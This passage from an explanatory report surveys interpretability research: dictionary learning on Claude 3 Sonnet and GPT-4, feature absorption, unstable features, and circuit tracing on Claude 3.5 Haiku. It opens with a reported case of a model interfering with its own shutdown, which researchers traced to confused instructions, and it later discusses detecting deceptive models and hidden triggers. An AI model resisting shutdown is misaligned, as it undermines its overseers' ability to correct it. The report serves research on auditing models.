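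The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the interference stopped completely. The model also complied when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better one, and asked it to allow this. Nanda concluded that the model had been confused about its instructions, and the team ended the project without using any of its more sophisticated tools.

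The team got its answer without having to examine the computations inside the model, so the case offers little support for mechanistic interpretability as a method. But researchers can't always rely on the chain of thought either. In another study that Nanda worked on, models sometimes gave inconsistent answers about which of two elements had the higher atomic number when the researchers swapped the elements' order. The models supported each answer with selected facts or arguments and never mentioned the order. Nanda thinks the more important question is whether a model could carry out a difficult harmful plan without revealing it in its written reasoning. If it could, researchers would need tools that let them examine more than that reasoning.

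Nanda would consider it very valuable to detect deceptive AI with even medium reliability. In practice this is fairly close to Amodei's goal for 2027, which also allows the tools to miss some problems. They differ more over what comes next. Amodei expects interpretability to become a dependable diagnostic test, while Nanda expects it to remain one safeguard among several.

### What small models can still teach

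Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can train them many times to find out whether a result depends on a detail of training. Anthropic did this with one of its early findings, that a one-layer transformer works partly through three-token patterns. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", for example, the model might predict "mind". When the team tried to reproduce the result, it proved unexpectedly sensitive to subtle problems in training. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the patterns made sense. The team recommended suspicion if fewer than about 10% did, because a researcher might then be interpreting mirages. A laboratory could hardly retrain a production model repeatedly to run such a check. But the team cautioned that its percentages came from models with one to four layers and could easily change in larger ones.

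Amodei, who runs a company with enormous computing resources, wrote that academics and independent researchers can study many parts of interpretability without such resources. Nanda similarly said that anyone with a good open reasoning model could have investigated the shutdown case.

The best-known mechanism to carry over from small models to larger ones is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Two attention heads do this together. The first adds to each token's representation the identity of the token before it, so the representation of "Dalloway" includes the information that it followed "Mrs". When the model reaches "Mrs" again, the second head uses this information to find "Dalloway" and raises the probability that it comes next.

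In 2021, Anthropic researchers studied the parameters of a model with only two layers of attention heads and worked out how some heads predict repeated text from the earlier copy. In a later study they looked for the same behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They gave the models a sequence of random tokens, then repeated it. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that picks out the right one on the second pass must be using the earlier copy. They found such heads in the larger models too.

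The evidence from the larger models covered only what the heads did on this test, so it didn't show that they do nothing but continue patterns. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant estimated that replacing the heads with a short program that only continued patterns exactly would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of their contribution to the model's performance. Another said this was about right given earlier experiments. So the mechanism does recur in larger models, but describing the heads as continuing patterns leaves out most of what they contribute.

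Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had a fuller explanation of one attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words from earlier in the text. They tested it on the full range of text, not just on examples that suited it. A broad version explained 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version explained 30% to 40%. The sceptics in the dialogue didn't consider the explanation complete, but the researchers had at least measured how much of the effect it left unexplained.

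Anthropic returned to toy models in 2025 to study interference weights, after its work on large models had encountered them. Defenders of small models consider the approach successful when an explanation worked out with few resources, and tested more strictly than a large model allows, also holds in a larger model. This can work only if the small model has the behaviour being studied. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes this point about the models of 2023, which he considers incapable of significant deception. He compares studying alignment risks in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can study how models repeat names in a two-layer model, but they can't study deception there because a model that small can't plan it.

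## Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic described the step from its one-layer model to a commercial one as an engineering challenge, because models of that size need heavy parallel computation, and a scientific risk, because large models behave differently from small ones. Templeton and colleagues took that step in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied the version that customers were using at the time, which had already been finetuned from a text predictor into an assistant.

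### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained its dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so its dictionaries take less compute to train and run. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary may recover a feature spread across several of those layers as a single feature. The team also expected the middle of the model to contain interesting abstract features.

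The training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data. It included no images and none of the human-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had finetuned the model. The dictionaries were therefore fitted to activations quite unlike those in Sonnet's everyday use.

The team rescaled the activations to a standard average size, then trained three dictionaries on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three used the L1 penalty with $\lambda = 5$.

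With a given amount of compute, researchers can train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer, because the compute needed depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and recorded the training loss for each. The results followed scaling laws, meaning that they changed in a regular way with compute. The lowest loss the team could reach fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same proportion.

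The best number of features and the best number of training steps also grew as power laws in compute, with features growing somewhat faster. For example, if the exponents were 0.6 for features and 0.4 for steps (invented values), a team with 100 times the compute should train a dictionary about 16 times as large for about 6 times as many steps. The Anthropic team used the trends it observed to set the number of steps for the largest dictionary.

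Small trials could therefore guide an expensive run, which matters for anyone who wants to repeat the work on a bigger model. But the training loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity. The team found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but said it had little confidence that the loss was the best measure. In another experiment, a different sparsity penalty improved the usual metrics but made the features harder to interpret, and the team didn't know why.

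### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The largest dictionary has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. To check more than the best examples, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (a clean match with the label). The strong activations matched the label well and the weak ones less so. Three other features gave similar results, but the team had chosen all four because they were easy to interpret. The team tested randomly drawn features separately.

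These ratings show whether the bridge is present when the feature fires, but not whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present. The latter is harder to measure because researchers have no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, the team gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

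The feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Some features fire on almost any image, so the team left out those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active.

The bridge feature is active alongside related features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next four most active features were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The dictionary therefore described the activation with a mixture of specific and general features.

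### Abstract features

The one-layer model of 2023 had mostly shallow features, such as one that predicted biology nouns after the word "the". Some of Sonnet's features are much more abstract. One fires both on security flaws in code and on general discussion of them.

Another feature responds to functions that add numbers, whatever the functions are called. It fires on the function name "bar" if the function adds two numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It also fires if "bar" calls a second function that does the adding. To test whether the feature affects Sonnet's answers, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a function that multiplied 1 by 2 and forced the feature to five times its highest observed value. Sonnet gave the result as 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

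A third feature fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on other programming mistakes, such as division by zero. It was the only concrete example the team had found of a code feature that works across such different programming languages. More basic features for Python code also fired on similar languages such as Java, but not on distant ones such as Haskell.

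These results bear on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's worry that a dictionary will miss a danger that its training text never triggers. Templeton and colleagues hoped that a feature might respond to real cases of a danger even if the training text only discussed it abstractly. The responses to images offer some support, since the images were very different from anything in the training data. But people have written a great deal about the Golden Gate Bridge and security flaws, so a secret trigger that the training text never even mentions would be a harder test.

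### Steering Sonnet towards the bridge

The team steered the bridge feature to find out whether it affects what Sonnet writes. At every token, they split the middle-layer activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the part it missed. They set the bridge feature in the reconstruction to ten times its highest observed value, added the missed part back unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. Anthropic reported that, with the feature at this setting, Sonnet replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form. Sonnet normally answers that it is an AI model and has no physical form.

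Anthropic then let the public talk to a steered version of the model for 24 hours. It had steered the model without adding instructions to the prompt or training it further. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on the Golden Gate Bridge toll, and its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. The software developer Simon Willison, in his own *Golden Gate Claude*, reported that when he asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

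The experiment is good evidence that the label fits, because the team chose the label by looking at text where the feature was active, and the feature then had the expected effect in conversations where it would normally have been inactive.

Steering is weaker evidence about what a feature does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues usually saw interesting effects only when they pushed a feature beyond its observed range. They suspected that this was because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features normally fire together. At about 100 times the highest observed value, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over. Steering also can't show whether the dictionary captures enough of an activation for Sonnet to work without the rest, because the researchers added back whatever the dictionary had missed.

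### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Steering shows what a feature can do, but not which features Sonnet uses to answer a given question. To study this, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and the capital of California is Sacramento. The prompt doesn't mention the team, the city or the state. If Sonnet works through these steps, features for them should be active and should affect the answer.

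The most direct test is ablation, in which researchers set one feature to zero at one token, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. The team measured how much each ablation changed the gap between Sonnet's scores for Sacramento and Albany, the most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

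Ablation is slow because it takes a separate run for every active feature at every token. For a prompt of 15 tokens with 200 active features each, that would be 3,000 runs. A faster method, attribution, estimates the same effect from a gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as the activation changes. For feature $i$, the estimate is

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(z_{\text{Sacramento}} - z_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

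Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's value, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and each $z$ is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If a feature has a value of 50 but widens the gap between the two cities' scores by only 0.001 per unit, its attribution is 0.05. A feature with a value of 5 that widens the gap by 0.2 per unit has an attribution of 1, which is 20 times as large even though the feature is far less active. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the gap keeps changing at the same rate as the feature's value falls to zero.

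The team could not find the important features just by looking for the most active ones. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength across the prompt, the California feature 97th, and a feature for Los Angeles area codes 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

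A second prompt, about a man named John who wants to be alone, showed the same problem. Strongly active features included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be". The two features with the largest effect on Sonnet's answer that John feels "sad" represented a need to be alone and sadness. Across this prompt and the one about Bryant, attribution correlated with the ablation effects at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation strength.

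The features might have mattered only because they were related to Bryant, so the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of the team he played for. The expected answer is the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if Sonnet uses them to work out the state and its capital. This makes a loose association with Bryant a less likely explanation.

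Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared Sacramento with other wrong answers, they sometimes found features for trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. The team suspected the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer. The experiment doesn't show how one step leads to the next, because all the features come from the same point in the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to find the circuits that connect them.

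### What the dictionaries missed

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The paper doesn't report the more demanding measure, which is how much Sonnet's loss rises when the reconstructions replace the original activations.

The larger dictionaries also had far more dead features.

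| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features, from the first two columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | About 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the next largest but had only a little over four times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features.

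Not every additional live feature represents a new concept, either. Some of the extra features divided up concepts that the smaller dictionary already had. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Others covered concepts that the smaller dictionary had missed. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

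### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

To measure what was missing, the team checked whether particular concepts had their own features. They gave Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. A description that mentioned only physicists of the mid-20th century would not count as identifying Feynman, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

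Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, but rarely mentioned elements did not. Templeton and colleagues tested this on elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. In each of the three dictionaries, the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

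With 12 million live features, the threshold would be slightly less than one mention in 12 million tokens. The team calculated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. If 65% of the features were again dead, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total, about 85 times as many as Anthropic's largest. It would also need more training data, since a rare concept has to appear often enough for the dictionary to form a feature for it.

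The team speculated that the pattern might come from Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that the millionth most common item in a collection is about a millionth as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary forms features for the most common concepts first, doubling its size would extend it to concepts about half as frequent as the rarest it covered before.

These figures have two caveats. The dictionaries were trained on text that closely resembled Sonnet's training text, so the team couldn't tell which of the two texts determined what the dictionaries found. The dictionary might also represent the boroughs that lack their own feature through combinations of more general features, as with Olah's coffee shops. That would still be a problem for an auditor, because a search for a single feature with the right label would find nothing.

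### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues did not think they had found nearly all the features in even the one layer they studied. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. Anthropic said finding a full set would be cost-prohibitive with its methods at the time. To make the search more efficient, the team considered dictionaries that take less compute to run per feature and training methods that can find rare features from less data.

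Other limitations can't be solved with money alone. Without an agreed test of a dictionary's quality, the team couldn't tell whether it had found the right balance between accuracy and sparsity. A dictionary at the middle layer can't include what later layers add to a feature. The team also thought it plausible that some concepts correspond to curved surfaces with several dimensions rather than to single directions.

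The Sonnet study refutes the simplest version of the charge, that the methods fail on large models. Anthropic found interpretable features in a production model at a cost it was willing to pay, and some were more abstract than any in the one-layer study. But the concern about cost that Bricken and colleagues had raised still applied to a complete dictionary. The study also covered only one model, so it couldn't show how quickly the necessary dictionary size grows with model size.

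## Dictionary learning on GPT-4, and how much of a model a dictionary captures

In June 2024, a month after Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They also reported how well GPT-4 predicts text when it runs on the dictionary's reconstructions of its activations, which Anthropic had not reported for Sonnet. The predictions worsened much more than the usual measures suggest, and later work on smaller models casts doubt on whether larger dictionaries would fix this.

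### The TopK rule

An L1 penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly. Researchers choose $\lambda$, train the dictionary, and then find out how many features fire on a typical token. Gao and colleagues set the number in advance:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{pre}})\right) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{pre}}$$

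Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature values, and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The main training loss is just the reconstruction error, $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$.

Without a penalty on feature values, training does not push them down. In the earlier example, lowering the "Golden Gate Bridge" value from 5 to 4.5 reduced the loss under the L1 penalty, but with TopK and $k = 1$ the same change would raise the loss from 0 to 0.25.

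The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal.

Anthropic soon repeated the comparison on its own models. With a similar number of active features, TopK dictionaries reconstructed activations much better than L1 dictionaries. The team then rated 100 features without knowing which dictionary each came from, and found no discernible difference in interpretability between the two types. In a run with $k = 100$, dozens of features fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that the available tests didn't adequately measure what it cared about, which was whether a dictionary helps people understand how a model works.

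### Keeping features alive

When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, up to 90% of the features in a dictionary died. One of the two remedies they found was to start each feature with its encoder and decoder directions parallel, so that it initially responds to the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction.

The other was an extra term in the loss. During training, the team flagged features that had not fired for some time, typically 10 million tokens. It then used the most strongly activated of these, typically 512, to predict the error that the rest of the dictionary had left, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

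$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the prediction from the dead features, and $\alpha$ was typically 1/32. The extra term trains dead features to represent something the dictionary misses, and it adds only about 10% to the compute used in training.

Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet. OpenAI's dictionary therefore had about 15 million live features to Anthropic's 12 million, despite being half the size. OpenAI had solved much of the problem of dead features, but live features aren't necessarily interpretable.

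### What OpenAI tested on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues proposed several ways to judge a dictionary besides its reconstruction error. They reported only some of them for GPT-4.

| Measure | What it tests | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | How much worse the model predicts text when it runs on reconstructions | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery of hypothesised features | Whether one feature can answer a yes-or-no question about a text | Yes | Yes |
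| Explainability | Whether a simple pattern of tokens predicts when a feature fires | Yes | Not reported |
| Sparsity of downstream effects | Whether removing a feature changes a few predictions or many | Yes | Not reported |

For the recovery test, the team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a person is alive or whether a text is encoded in base64. For each task, the team tried every feature as a classifier and kept the best result. On GPT-4, scores improved as the dictionary trained, even though training didn't use the tasks' answers. The features also did better than individual numbers in the residual stream. But the test depends on researchers guessing which concepts a model should have features for.

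The explainability test used a program that looks for the shortest text that still makes a feature fire, then checks which tokens in it can vary. The resulting pattern might be a phrase with one word left open. On GPT-2 small, these patterns predicted feature activations best when the dictionary was large and few features were active at a time. The program can't express abstract descriptions, so it will miss the meaning of some features that a person would understand.

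To measure downstream effects, the team removed one feature at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed over 16 tokens. Removing a typical feature affected about 10% to 14% of these scores, by a measure of how widely the changes were spread, while removing one number from the residual stream affected about 60%. Features with such concentrated effects should be easier to study, but the effects were no longer so concentrated when $k$ reached 512, close to the stream's 768 dimensions.

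The evidence that GPT-4's features are interpretable is mostly anecdotal. Gao and colleagues tended to find more complex features in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small, including some that fired on the same concept in several languages and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. They also acknowledged that a large fraction of random activations did not fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), also said that many features fired with no clear pattern. The team trained its dictionaries on passages of only 64 tokens, which it thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

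### A tenth of GPT-4's training compute

When GPT-4 ran on the dictionary's reconstructions, its loss was as high as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Researchers calculate such a figure by measuring the loss with the reconstructions in place, then using a curve of loss against training compute to find how much compute a similar model would need to reach the same loss.

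The same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss on the older measure, which uses zeroing as its baseline. An example with invented losses shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose GPT-4's loss is normally 2.00, rises to 12.00 when the activations are replaced with zeros, and is 2.18 when they are replaced with the dictionary's reconstructions. The dictionary has recovered 9.82 of the 10 points that zeroing adds, or 98.2%. But language models improve slowly with compute. If lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times as much compute, then a model with a loss of 2.18 needs only 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

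Variance explained can also overstate how much of the model a dictionary captures, because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. The model may depend heavily on a direction that varies little, and an error in that direction would barely affect the score.

The compute figure is based on average loss, and two models with the same average loss can have different abilities, so GPT-4 with the dictionary in place may still contain knowledge that a smaller model lacks. OpenAI also lacked the compute to train the 16-million-feature dictionary until it stopped improving, so a longer run might have done better. On the other hand, the test replaced activations at only one layer. Replacing them at every layer would probably do more damage, since each layer would receive the errors of the ones before it.

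The figure also doesn't measure whether people understand the features. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing each feature's actual value with one predicted from its token pattern. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it, but the patterns didn't explain most of what the dictionary had captured. Richer descriptions would have done better, but the result shows that an accurate reconstruction can leave much unexplained.

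### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

Reconstruction error fell predictably as Gao and colleagues added features, but it did not seem to be heading for zero. For GPT-4 dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, they fitted this formula for the share of variance left unexplained by $n$ features with $k$ active at a time:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

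The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain $n$ at all, so it sets a floor that more features can't lower. With 128 active features, the formula gives these values:

| Features in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 18% |

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller dictionaries than those in the lower rows, so the values in those rows are extrapolations. The floor is also uncertain, since a separate fit of error against training compute in the peer-reviewed version of the paper levels off at 9%. But both fits suggest that a far larger dictionary would still miss much of what the largest one missed.

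Training a far larger dictionary would also take much more compute. The number of training tokens a GPT-4 dictionary needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. At that rate, going from 16.8 million features to a billion would take about 14 times as many tokens and around 850 times as much compute. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or even trillions of features.

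The team didn't fully understand why there was a floor, but suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can't describe efficiently. If GPT-4 doesn't use that noise, leaving it out would do no harm.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what dictionaries fail to capture in smaller, open-weight models. Chris Olah had compared undiscovered rare features to dark matter, but this paper uses the term for everything in an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. It studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on about 247,000 activations.

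They first tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear map, which can only rescale and mix the activation's numbers. The map predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. This linear part may include features that a larger dictionary would find. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it shrank as dictionaries grew. The nonlinear part, which the map couldn't predict, stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes with the same number of active features. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, but the team had too few dictionaries there to be sure.

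The nonlinear part of the error doesn't seem to consist of features the dictionary missed. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.

When the team restored each of the two parts of the error to Gemma 2 9B, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the same is true of GPT-4, even a larger dictionary would leave out information that the model uses.

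Engels and colleagues had limited success in reducing the nonlinear part. A better method of choosing feature values for each activation cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but almost none of the reduction came from the nonlinear part. Dictionaries for the layer's inputs, including the previous layer's output, each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. The team concluded that researchers should look for better dictionaries, not only bigger ones.

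### Features that fail to fire

A dictionary's features may not mean what they seem to, even where it reconstructs an activation perfectly. Larger dictionaries often split a general feature into more specific ones, as Anthropic's did with San Francisco. This can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Someone who wants to find all words starting with that letter can use both.

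Chanin and colleagues also identified a more serious problem, which they called absorption. One feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary appeared to fire on words that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" fired and supplied the first-letter information, because its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name S as the word's first letter, but removing the feature had no significant effect if the team first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

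Training rewards this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two, which is also why it favoured the single "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the earlier example. To get the smaller penalty, the general feature must stay inactive on "short", even though its description still applies.

To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary on artificial data with four known features. When the features appeared independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature appeared only if another was present, the dictionary merged the specific feature with the general one and stopped the general one from firing in those cases. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent it.

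First letters are a convenient test because the correct answer is known for every word. An auditor looking for deception would have no such list of correct answers. If a more specific feature had absorbed some cases of deception, the general deception feature could look reliable on every example the auditor checked and still fail to fire on the cases that were absorbed.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

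If features are the basic parts of a model, two dictionaries trained the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on three models. For Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model, they trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired features across the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched closely.

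The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features per dictionary, the share was 30%. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single dictionary is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features that another run would find.

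Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew, and that it was lower for TopK than for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary used TopK and was over a hundred times the size of the largest one they tested, so a second run might overlap with it less, though longer training did increase the overlap. Other researchers had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results partly to smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty.

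Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, approached the same question by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so it had been incomplete. When the team trained an autoencoder on the larger dictionary's feature directions, many of them broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, which showed that the larger dictionary didn't consist of basic units either. They suggested that researchers choose a dictionary size to suit the task, since no size gives the one correct list of features.

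More recent work makes the disagreement between dictionaries look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run, across several models and types of dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

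Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features can reflect something real. Two people can describe the same flat field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. In an artificial model, they found that dictionaries could likewise recover the same small group of dimensions while dividing it into different features. So two dictionaries may agree about a model more than a feature-by-feature comparison suggests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary that functions well won't necessarily have reproducible features.

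### How far the charge holds

On this evidence, the critics were right that dictionaries capture too little to give a complete account of a large model. The stability results make it easier to trust the features that contribute most, but they don't account for what the reconstruction leaves out. More compute would narrow the gap, though the GPT-4 scaling laws and the Gemma results both suggest that closing it would also require a change of method.

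An incomplete dictionary can still help an auditor find problems, because a well-tested feature for deception gives a reason to investigate when it fires. But the auditor can't conclude that the model is honest just because the feature is silent. A more specific feature may have fired in its place, or the relevant information may be in the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This is a serious obstacle to enumerative safety, which depends on showing that dangerous features are absent.

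## Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Sonnet study of 2024 found features for Kobe Bryant, California and capital cities active on the same prompt, but it couldn't show how one led to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing such connections and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study how Haiku responds to particular prompts.

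### A transcoder that spans layers

A sparse autoencoder is an awkward tool for tracing a computation, because it describes what an activation contains and not how a layer produced it. A transcoder imitates the layer instead. It takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, using only a few active features. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature values at that layer are

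$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

and the predicted MLP output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The prediction for the third layer, for example, adds up contributions from features at layers one, two and three. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

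The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 16 billion tokens, including some of Haiku's finetuning data, whereas the Sonnet dictionaries were trained only on pretraining-style text. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Features that span layers make the resulting diagrams shorter. A model often strengthens the same concept in one layer after another, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents every repetition as a new feature. On a prompt about Copenhagen, such transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features at the first layer. This is one answer to Olah's second hurdle, features that a model spreads over several layers. The drawback is that the cross-layer transcoder no longer has the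 same structure as the model it imitates.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Researchers train a transcoder once per model and can then use it to trace as many prompts as they like.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Researchers can build a replacement model by swapping out every MLP block for a trained transcoder's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a small research model with 18 layers. The replacement, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so very predictable words didn't inflate the figure.

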